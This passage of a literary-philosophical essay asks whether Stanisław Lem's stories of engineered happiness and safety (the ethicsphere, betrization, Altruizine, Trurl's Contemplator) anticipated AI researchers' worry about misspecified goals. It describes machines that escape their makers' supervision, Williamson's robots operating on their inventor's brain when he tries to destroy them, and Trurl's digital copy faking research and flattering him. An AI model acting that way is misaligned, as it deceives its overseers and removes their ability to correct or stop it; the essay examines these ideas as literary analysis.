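The director of the institute responsible for improving the environment demonstrates this by inviting Tichy to slap him. Tichy swings, and his jacket sleeve stiffens like a tin pipe. When he gives up on hitting the man, the cloth goes limp again. The director explains that aggression releases adrenaline, tenses the muscles and changes the electric charge of the skin, and that the devices respond to these signs. Tichy asks what would happen if he took off his jacket. He notices that his shirt is stiffening too, so he strips to the waist, plants his feet and swings again. The floor turns slippery, and he falls flat.

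The devices detect bodily signs of aggression in the attacker and of fear in the victim. Kobiela points out that a well-matched sadomasochistic couple could therefore carry on undisturbed. Lem expected the devices to get better at distinguishing sport, play and sex from crime, so boxing might survive in Luzania, though only in a completely safe form. The devices also cushion collisions, break down poisons and treat disease. Lem joked elsewhere that similar particles would slow bomb fragments until people could pick them out of the air.

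Adrenaline and fear are proxies for harm. A calm swindler can ruin a family with a contract without showing any aggression, and his victims may smile as they sign. The signs can also make harmless movements look like attacks. Suppose the people of a city make a million sudden movements towards each other every day, and 100 are real attacks. If the devices stop 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly stop only 1 percent of the harmless movements, they prevent 99 attacks and interfere with about 10,000 innocent gestures. To bother only about one innocent person for each attack they stopped, they would have to wrongly stop just one in 10,000 harmless movements. How much freedom people lose therefore depends heavily on how accurate the devices are.

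Many Luzanians travel to Kurdlandia, which has no ethicsphere, to get away from all this protection and spend time in natural surroundings. Tichy's arrival gives others an opportunity. The devices have never dealt with a visitor from another planet, so some Luzanians kidnap him and try to kill him.

### Changing people or changing their surroundings

In Kobiela's comparison, betrization works from inside a person by changing their motivations, while the ethicsphere works from outside and intervenes only when somebody acts.

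| | Betrization | Ethicsphere |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Every child's brain | The clothes, floors and air around everyone |
| When it acts | Once, early in life | Whenever someone begins an attack |
| The wish to hurt | Loses most of its force | Remains, but the attempt fails |
| What else people lose | Most of their willingness to take risks | The chance to face real danger |
| Way out | None for those already treated | A trip to Kurdlandia |

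In the earlier formula, score = *g*(*v*(*p*(*s*))), betrization changes valuation, *v*. The ethicsphere changes the state of the world, *s*, as designers hope an AI will, but the Luzanians still want to escape. Keeping an AI away from people's brains would rule out the electrodes and the mascons, but it wouldn't guarantee a world that anyone enjoys.

Kobiela thinks critics have misunderstood both projects. He regards them as safety programmes with misleading names, and suggests calling them something like "securitisation" and the "securitosphere". He thinks people should judge them by how well they work and how much suffering they prevent, not by whether they make anybody virtuous. This is fair to betrization but less fair to the ethicsphere. Its declared purpose in the novel is to rid society of crime, vice, poverty, disasters and "all other evil", so critics can reasonably ask whether it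 makes Luzania good.

### Straitjackets and lampshades

On the way to Encja, Tichy passes the time with computer models of famous thinkers. The model of Bertrand Russell calls the ethicsphere a vast number of little individual prisons and "invisible straitjackets", and says that any sufficiently powerful drive towards universal happiness ends in building jails. Kobiela replies that a prison takes away a person's liberty, whereas the ethicsphere only makes bad actions fail. His reply holds as long as the devices stop only bad actions and somebody trustworthy decides which those are, since the same sleeve could also stiffen whenever its wearer tried to post a leaflet.

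Some people may also find it worse to want to do harm and be unable to than to have no such wish. Kobiela cites the scholar Łukasz Kucharczyk, who considers Luzania morally more doubtful than the world of betrization because attacks that always fail breed a special kind of frustration. His example is a scene of thwarted violence in a sandpit. Most critics prefer the ethicsphere because it leaves people's minds alone. But some Luzanians kidnap a visitor, which gives Kucharczyk some support because it shows that their society is still aggressive.

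The lawyer Finkelstein, another of the models Tichy has on board, has a more powerful answer to Russell. *Granice modernizacji, rubieże utopii. Przypadek Wizji lokalnej Stanisława Lema* (Hryniewicz, 2023) quotes his speech at length. At fifteen, Finkelstein was in a death camp, where a deputy commandant ordered another prisoner to tattoo a picture on his back. The officer wanted the skin for a lampshade to give his wife for her birthday. Finkelstein survived because an air raid on Hamburg killed her first. Since then he has thought that the absence of misery ought to be enough for people, and that there are things nobody may do for the sake of anything else.

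Kobiela quotes a passage from the novel about whether it isn't better when nobody can make anybody into a lampshade. The passage includes the concession that preventing evil is hard on those who are unhappy unless others suffer, "but let them be unhappy". This is the strongest case for the ethicsphere because it doesn't depend on safety making the Luzanians happy or good. Anyone who objects that the freedom to do wrong is valuable in itself has to be able to defend that view to Finkelstein.

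Lem was less sure. In the essays that Kobiela cites, he calls Luzania a "synthetically incapacitated" society, whose members behave well because of outside pressure rather than their own morality. He finds its synthetic goodness highly suspect, yet he doesn't think anyone can say in the abstract whether it would be worth accepting. When researchers later began to develop clothes that monitor the wearer's health and suggest how to behave, he wrote that he would rather do without such close attention. He thought it hard to tell a vest's gentle suggestions from subtle coercion.

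### Who drives the horses

The Luzanians adopted the ethicsphere out of desperation. Anix, one of their oldest philosophers, tells Tichy that it was a straw for a drowning society to clutch at, never a vision of perfection. Prosperity had made people thoughtless and violent, and Luzania had come close to war and self-destruction. "We had no other way," he says. Jarzębski sees both the totalitarian and the democratic state on Encja as cages for a drive to cross every limit, a drive that would otherwise end in ruin.

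Anix's claim, like Symington's, is hard to check. He also has a personal interest in it, because the devices have taken over his bodily functions and keep him alive.

The Luzanians have come to depend on the devices for much more than protection. Hryniewicz describes how their science grew too large to manage. Any given question had already been studied, but nobody knew where to find the answer. The Luzanians calculated that within about fifty years every university computer would be busy searching for existing results. So they abolished science done by people and handed it over to the *bystry*, which were faster and more reliable. People kept only the humanities, which were too illogical to automate. The ethicsphere now depends on scientific work done by its own devices.

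According to the novel, the devices are no more in revolt than wheat in a field. They go on doing the job they were made for and keep getting better at it, until the result is something nobody could have imagined at the beginning. By then, nobody can tell whether the Luzanians are directing the devices or the other way round.

This part of the worry about AI applies even when the goal is something other than happiness and is well worded. Even if the first designers said exactly what they meant by harm, the devices could find ways of preventing it that the designers never considered, and no Luzanian would be able to examine them. If Lem is right that the Luzanians' good behaviour comes from outside, switching the devices off would also be dangerous, because people who had never needed to restrain themselves would suddenly be able to hurt each other.

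Lem compares the process to a carriage ride. At first the horses obey the reins and the whip, but they gather speed, and soon the driver is only a passenger on a road he doesn't know. Lem adds in the novel that horses can still be turned round, but a civilisation can't be turned so easily.

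## Whether Lem anticipated the AI worry

Lem's runaway carriage, the Phools laid out as discs, and the sleepers who don't know they are lying in the snow all look a lot like what AI researchers fear. The claim that Lem saw the AI worry coming could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

### Resemblance, anticipation and influence

The weakest claim is *resemblance*, meaning only that the outcomes look alike. Anyone can check it by comparing the endings. For example, a ward full of people with electrodes in their heads resembles a restaurant full of people who think their gruel is pheasant.

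Lem anticipated the AI worry if his stories show the same mechanism at work. Someone or something in the story must choose an action because it scores well on a stated goal, and the action must satisfy that goal while defeating its purpose. A story doesn't qualify if a machine breaks down or a tyrant only pretends to want people happy, even if it ends the same way.

*Influence* is the historical claim that later writers took the idea from Lem. The evidence has to come from those writers, in a citation, a letter, an interview, or a borrowed detail so peculiar that two people are unlikely to have invented it separately. They must also have been able to read the story before they wrote.

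Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but influence doesn't imply anticipation, since somebody could borrow the Contemplator just as a funny picture. Lem could also have fully explained the AI worry without any AI researcher reading him.

### The stories side by side

In the table, "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness" has two rows because the Contemplator and Trurl's digital copy fail in different ways. The last row gives Bostrom's example for comparison.

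| Story | Who acts | Stated goal | Shortcut | Optimiser present? | Is correction still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Twenty-Fourth Voyage | A governing machine | Absolute order | Turn the citizens into discs | Yes | At first, but not once everybody is a disc |
| *Return from the Stars* | Legislators and doctors | An end to violence | Weaken aggression in every child | No | With difficulty, because untreated children would grow up among defenceless adults |
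| "Altruizine" | A hermit with a drug | Universal compassion | Drive sufferers out of range | Only the townspeople | Unlikely, because the wind has spread the drug |
| "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness" (Contemplator) | Trurl | Perfect happiness | Build someone who enjoys everything | Trurl, up to a point | Yes, he can look at the result and start again |
| "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness" (copy) | Trurl's digital copy | A recipe for happiness | Pretend to be working on it | Yes, but for its own benefit | Only after Trurl finds out |
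| *The Futurological Congress* | Officials with drugs | Comfort for a dying world | Hide the world from people | No | Hardly, because nobody complains |
| *Observation on the Spot* | Molecule-sized devices | Preventing harm | Make attacks physically impossible | Probably, since they keep improving | Doubtful |
| Bostrom's example | A superintelligent AI | "Make us happy" | Put electrodes in the pleasure centres | Yes | No |

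None of these stories has a machine that pursues human happiness and has no other standard for judging the result. The two parts of the AI worry, an optimising machine and the goal of happiness, appear in separate stories almost twenty years apart. The Phools' machine is the clearest optimiser, but the Phools asked it for order. Trurl does aim for happiness, but he recognises that what he has built is inadequate.

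The ethicsphere comes closest to combining them. Its devices have a benevolent goal, they get better at pursuing it, and the people they serve lose the ability to supervise them. But the Luzanians suffer mainly from the goal itself, since complete protection is what their ancestors asked for.

### The case for Lem

In each story, something engineered stands in for happiness or goodness. Order replaces prosperity, a copied feeling replaces concern, and adrenaline in the blood stands in for the intention to do harm. Lem even supplies a unit for measuring happiness. AI researchers worry about the same substitution when they discuss proxies.

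Lem's inventors, such as Trurl, Bonhomius and the founders of the ethicsphere, also mean well, and their inventions aren't hostile to anyone. By contrast, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the artificial workers rise up and kill almost everybody. When a villain or a revolt causes the disaster, readers can hope that kinder engineers or more obedient machines would prevent it, but Lem's stories mostly rule that out.

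The inventions in these stories cause trouble even though they work as designed. The Contemplator is delighted, Altruizine copies feelings through walls, and betrization reduces aggression by the percentage in the textbook. More careful chemistry would have made Altruizine purer without fixing the problem.

The most impressive parallel is that the victims can't object. People turned into discs can't complain, and neither can a man who wrongly believes he is driving a car, so the treatment removes the evidence that it failed. Yudkowsky made a related point decades later about the frowning programmers.

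But Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has all four features, and it contains no AI. The features establish a strong resemblance and show that Lem understood manufactured happiness very well. Anticipating the AI worry also requires the search for a high-scoring action. The best evidence of that search is Trurl's decision to build someone easy to please instead of helping the people he had met, a shortcut that real programmers would have to block.

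### Objections and replies

A sceptic will first notice how human Lem's characters are. Trurl is vain and in low spirits, his copy is lazy, and Symington loses his temper. Sobota (2022), in *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości* (roughly, "Stanisław Lem's vision of the future human"), finds that Lem's central question is what will become of human beings, not just how technology will change. It seems a stretch to read stories about vanity and laziness as warnings about a machine that is neither vain nor lazy.

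The reply is that the mechanism works the same way whether people or a program do the searching. The crowd in "Altruizine" finds the easy way to end its pain as reliably as a program would. This reply works for the crowd but less well for Trurl. If perfect happiness had been his only objective, he would have been satisfied with the Contemplator, or built a thousand more. He is disappointed because he also has ordinary judgement, and so recognises the Contemplator as a shortcut. The AI in Bostrom's example has no goal that would make it act on such judgement.

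Another objection is that Lem was writing about Stalinism, informers, LSD and overpopulation, not AI. According to Culture.pl's summary, Polish critics described the world of *The Futurological Congress* as a society "lied to not with words but with chemicals", and the Polish authorities lied to society every day.

But a satire about one thing can also show how another works. Planned economies were full of proxies. A famous cartoon in the Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil* showed a factory that had met its weight target by making one gigantic nail. The cartoon wasn't about AI, but it shows how a target can be met without serving its purpose. Someone who had lived under such planning could have learned how this happens without a computer. I think the objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that Lem anticipated the AI worry, though it is a good reason not to say that he was *warning* about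 AI.

The complaint that Lem never makes a general claim about optimisers is harder to answer. We might expect a writer who had anticipated the argument, and not just some examples of it, to say somewhere that a powerful optimiser given any badly chosen goal tends to cause disaster. Lem wrote hundreds of essays in which he could have said this.

The best reply comes from *Summa Technologiae*. On its opening pages, Lem defines technologies as means to goals that a society has chosen, and also to "those goals that no one has identified at the outset". His fourth chapter, on artificial intelligence, has a section on the morality of *homeostats*, systems that keep themselves stable by feedback, and another on "electrocracy", or government by machine. In *Existential Technologies*, the philosopher Bogna Konior says that Lem also discusses the danger of leaving too much responsibility to machines,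 which he calls *kryptokracja*, hidden rule. She quotes his remark that he isn't demonising impersonal regulators, but that it is as if "it is Nobody who approaches us", this time "for our own good". Such a regulator would act for our benefit without being a person, and the name recalls Homer's Odysseus, who tells the Cyclops Polyphemus that he is called Nobody and then blinds him.

That is a striking description of what AI researchers fear, but Lem's general claim differs from theirs. His theme in *Summa* is that people never fully know what they are doing. Konior quotes him as saying that civilisation functions as it must and not as it wishes. This applies to the motor car as much as to Altruizine. The distinctive part of the AI argument is that more capable machines are more dangerous, and Lem's claim gives no reason to think so.

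Lem's background in cybernetics may explain the difference. He had learned to think about homeostats, machines such as thermostats that keep something within limits and can stop once they have succeeded. The AI worry is mostly about machines that maximise and have no such stopping point, like Bostrom's AI, so this objection mostly stands.

The last objection is that the resemblance may be a product of hindsight. Konior counts roughly twenty novels, dozens of short stories and hundreds of essays by Lem. Anyone who searches that much writing for a modern worry will probably find a match. If each of 100 works independently had a 3 percent chance of resembling a given worry by accident, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. Readers find similar matches on other subjects. For example, the blog post *"The Cyberiad" by Stanisław Lem* (2016) credits the book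 with trapping someone in nested dreams 45 years before the film *Inception*.

Lem came back to manufactured happiness or goodness for about thirty years, and in "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness" Klapaucius cites the Altruizine disaster as a reason not to try again. The examples are therefore not random, but they show only a lasting interest in manufactured happiness, which nobody doubts. The selection also leaves out schemes that work, such as the agathotropic hormone and the plan to join two armies into two peaceful minds. A fair count of Lem's schemes for improving people would include these successes, and would make him look less like a man with a theory that such schemes always fail.

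### Older warnings

Stories about wishes granted too literally are very old. King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he can't eat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls giving an AI the wrong objective "the King Midas problem." The comparison works only for the wording of the wish. The god applies a fixed rule, so nothing searches for a clever way to carry it out, and when Midas begs for help, Dionysus tells him to wash the gift off in a river.

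Rujević begins even further from AI, with Croesus, the king of Lydia. The oracle at Delphi told Croesus that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Rujević groups this with *Macbeth* as a story about terms that people had failed to define. The story illustrates that well, but it differs from a perverse instantiation, in which a machine acts on the words it is given. The oracle took no orders from Croesus and gave him no help, and he misunderstood what it said.

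Huxley's novel (1932) is much closer to Lem. Its World State breeds people for their jobs, conditions them in their sleep to like those jobs, and gives them a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, explains that they have given up great art, free science and religion in exchange for stability. He resembles Symington, but he knows exactly what they have given up, and he can send people who don't fit in to islands. The novel shows human wireheading on a huge scale, among people whom the state has designed to consent to it. There is no optimiser, however, and the rulers got the result they intended.

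Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) fits the AI worry better than anything in Lem. After seeing his science used in a terrible war, an inventor builds robots called humanoids with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The humanoids follow it sincerely. Since almost everything people do is a little dangerous, they forbid driving, most tools and nearly every sport, leaving people nothing to do but sit. They also treat unhappiness as a medical problem. When the inventor tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and praises them.

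The story contains nearly all of the five premises. The directive covers only part of what people want, the humanoids are extremely competent, and surgery is an easy and lasting cure for discontent. The directive's word "obey" would seem to weaken the match, but guarding people from harm takes priority whenever the two conflict. The inventor notices the problem but can't correct it, because he built the machines so that nobody could interfere with them. If any single story deserves credit for anticipating the worry, it is this one, which appeared about six years before the Phools.

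Norbert Wiener then stated the general principle in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960). He discussed machines that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. He argued that if people use a machine too fast for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared such a machine to the broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the apprentice nearly drowns.

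Wiener's sentence contains the first and fifth premises, and the learning machines supply the second. Russell quotes the sentence in his own warnings about AI. Lem had been reading Wiener's books since the late 1940s, though that doesn't show he read this article. Lem and the AI researchers could therefore resemble each other because both drew on Wiener, without either having borrowed from the other.

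### What Lem added

The idea that a literal-minded helper is dangerous and the idea of drugged contentment both predate Lem. Several other ideas seem to be his, at least in comparison with these predecessors.

One of Lem's additions is to change who is made happy. Midas, Huxley's citizens and Williamson's inventor are all people to whom something happens. Trurl sees that the goal of producing happiness leaves open whose happiness counts, and that a new mind is easier to satisfy than an old one. A programmer who had read only Williamson would think to forbid brain surgery but might not think to forbid the Contemplator. Bostrom's hedonium is the same idea, presented seriously.

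Lem also lets his makers learn from their mistakes and fail again. Huxley and Williamson each describe one finished system, but Trurl and the other reformers in Lem's work go from drugs to new beings to miniature societies to intelligent surroundings, and each design avoids some fault of another. The ethicsphere, for example, leaves people's minds alone, unlike betrization. This pattern, spread over thirty years of Lem's fiction, is much like the exchange in which an AI's designers forbid it to paralyse faces and it turns to the brain instead.

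The third is the assistant who fakes the research. Williamson's inventor tries to fix his machines himself, but Trurl hands the problem of happiness to another mind, which tells him what he wants to hear. This is the most modern scene in the stories, because people might one day ask an AI to research how to make AI safe, and somebody would have to judge its reports.

The mechanics of Altruizine are original too. Many writers had imagined drugs that make people feel good, but Lem imagined one that gives people an incentive, and he worked out consequences that the drug's inventor hadn't foreseen. Of all these stories, this one comes closest to an argument that could be written in symbols.

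### What scholars of Lem and AI have discussed

Scholars who write about Lem's ideas on AI have mostly passed over the happiness stories. Krzanowski and Polak write that Lem said sixty years ago, and more precisely, what Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates are saying about AI now. They base this on five stories from *The Cyberiad*, which do not include "Altruizine".

One of the five is "Trurl's Machine", in which an eight-storey thinking machine insists that two and two make seven. Trurl kicks and insults it until it tears itself from its foundations and chases him. Krzanowski and Polak compare it to Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything within reach into them. The comparison doesn't work, because the two failures are almost opposites. The paper-clip AI does its job well and without malice, whereas Trurl's machine can't add and is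 furious. The story does fit their broader point that a machine may have a logic of its own.

Krzanowski and Polak also discuss "Trurl's Electronic Bard", which is a better example than the one they use. In the story, Trurl builds a machine that writes poetry. By their summary, it produces masterpieces faster than anyone can want them and ends up turning stars and galaxies into verse. Nobody can switch it off, so it is hauled to a dark corner of the universe. This is far more like a galaxy full of paper clips or molecular smiley faces, but Krzanowski and Polak take the story as a lesson about the emptiness of synthetic art.

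Another of their five stories contains a deliberate perverse instantiation. The pirate Pugg robs travellers of information, and he wants all of it so long as it is new and true. To defeat him, the constructors build a device that reads facts out of the motion of atoms and overwhelms him with true information. Krzanowski and Polak compare Pugg to the internet and draw a warning about information overload. Lem certainly understood that fulfilling a wish literally can harm the person who made it, but he didn't put that idea at the centre of the happiness stories.

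Miś (2026), in *Imagining the Future with More-than-Human Perspective in Stanisław Lem's Bajki robotów*, reads "Trurl's Machine" differently. Miś draws on the theorist Donna Haraway, who treats machines as participants in social life rather than mere tools. On this reading, the machine's "seven" is an assertion of independence, and its refusal to answer more mathematical questions resembles a strike. Miś also notes that the machine in "How the World Was Saved" goes beyond what its operators meant when Klapaucius orders "Negative" and gets a whole antiworld. This is the closest any of these scholars comes to the concept of perverse instantiation, but Miś is interested in it as a sign of agency. In "Trurl's Machine", by contrast, town officials hold Trurl responsible for the loss of sixteen houses.

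In *Artificial Instinct*, Zebrowski (2021) uses Lem to argue against the worry about AI. Zebrowski sees no reason to expect a general superintelligence and calls Lem's robot fiction "one giant mockery of this idea". Lem's robots lie, sulk and philosophise, and Zebrowski thinks builders of human-like minds should expect the same. In "A Good Shellacking", Klapaucius receives a machine said to grant every wish, but Trurl is hiding inside it. Zebrowski compares this to companies that advertise AI and quietly employ people to do the work.

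If Zebrowski is right, Lem was mocking Bostrom's idea before Bostrom proposed it, so he can hardly be said to have anticipated Bostrom's worry. But Lem mocks Trurl's boasting while taking the consequences of Trurl's machines quite seriously. Zebrowski also wrote in 2021, when it was easier to dismiss general-purpose AI, and relied on Lem's fiction alone because it had been available in English for much longer than his essays. The essays better support the case for Lem as a theorist of machine intelligence.

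Konior does use the essays, and is most interested in the *gnostic machine*, Lem's name for a device that would produce scientific theories too complex for any person to follow. She thinks today's neural networks are an early version, and cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining them in terms a biologist could check. Her essay doesn't discuss the happiness stories either. She sets Lem against *longtermism*, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, because she doubts that anyone can know which technologies will turn out well. Many people who worry about AI are longtermists, so Konior would presumably object to calling Lem their forerunner.

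These scholars agree that Lem matters for AI but disagree about whose side he is on. I suspect they pass over the happiness stories because someone looking for Lem on AI will choose the stories with thinking machines in them. Sobota's *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa* ("The Mirror of Humanity") compares Lem's artificial minds with Philip K. Dick's and focuses on consciousness, morality and the Turing test. The happiness stories are full of drugs, so they have attracted critics interested in ethics and utopia, such as Kobiela and Hryniewicz.

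### Traces of influence

There is good evidence that Lem influenced one reader, though not about AI risk. According to Lem.pl's *A Kingdom in the Box*, *The Cyberiad* inspired Will Wright, the creator of the computer game *The Sims*. The relevant story is "The Seventh Sally", in which Trurl builds a deposed tyrant a miniature kingdom to rule. The evidence is good because it connects a specific reader to a particular story and a product that resembles it.

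Lem's traces are much fainter in discussions of the AI worry. Pablo Stafforini, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to people who worry about AI, has posted most of the Altruizine leaflet on his website. He files it under "altruism" and "pharmacology" without comment. The website of Gwern Branwen, a writer well known in the same circles, keeps a copy of Lem's *Trurl's Electronic Bard* (1974) with its material on AI poetry. Some people near the debate have evidently read and enjoyed Lem, but neither page connects him with the problem of giving an AI the goal of making people happy.

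AI researchers had the chance to read Lem. In 1981 Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted three of his stories, including "The Seventh Sally", in *The Mind's I*, an anthology about minds and machines that became a favourite among people interested in AI. None of the three is about making people happy, though, so even proof that researchers drew on the anthology wouldn't show that they got the worry from Lem. "Altruizine" was also available in English early enough to influence them, but the English translation of *Summa* came out too late for the smiley-face dispute.

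Zebrowski offers some indirect evidence of what AI ethicists read. These ethicists constantly cite Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, usually to reject them. *Moral Machines* (2009), a standard textbook, devotes at least eighteen pages to the laws, and nine chapters of a 2012 anthology on robot ethics mention them. Zebrowski finds it "more or less unheard of" for serious writers in the field to start from Lem. Lem is therefore unlikely to have had a large influence on the field, though people don't always cite fiction they read when they were young.

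The drug that Yudkowsky mentioned to Hibbard in 2003, "euphoride", has the same name as the one that Williamson's robots give to unhappy people in *The Humanoids* (1949), his sequel to "With Folded Hands". The name is unusual enough to suggest a debt to Williamson rather than to Lem, whose stories have no drug called that. Yudkowsky may have picked the word up second-hand, but it probably goes back to Williamson.

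A web search for Yudkowsky and Lem together turns up no statement that Yudkowsky took anything from the stories. This is weak evidence, because he has written an enormous amount and search engines cover old mailing lists badly. It is not known whether Bostrom, Hibbard or Loosemore ever mentioned Lem, and finding out would mean going through their books, papers and correspondence. Any of the four could have got the idea from Lem, but nothing so far supports the claim that they did.

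Whether or not Lem influenced the worry about AI, AI is now being used to adapt his work. Yaniv Golan directed an online graphic-novel edition of Lem's "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness," for which one AI system wrote the prompts and another drew the pictures.
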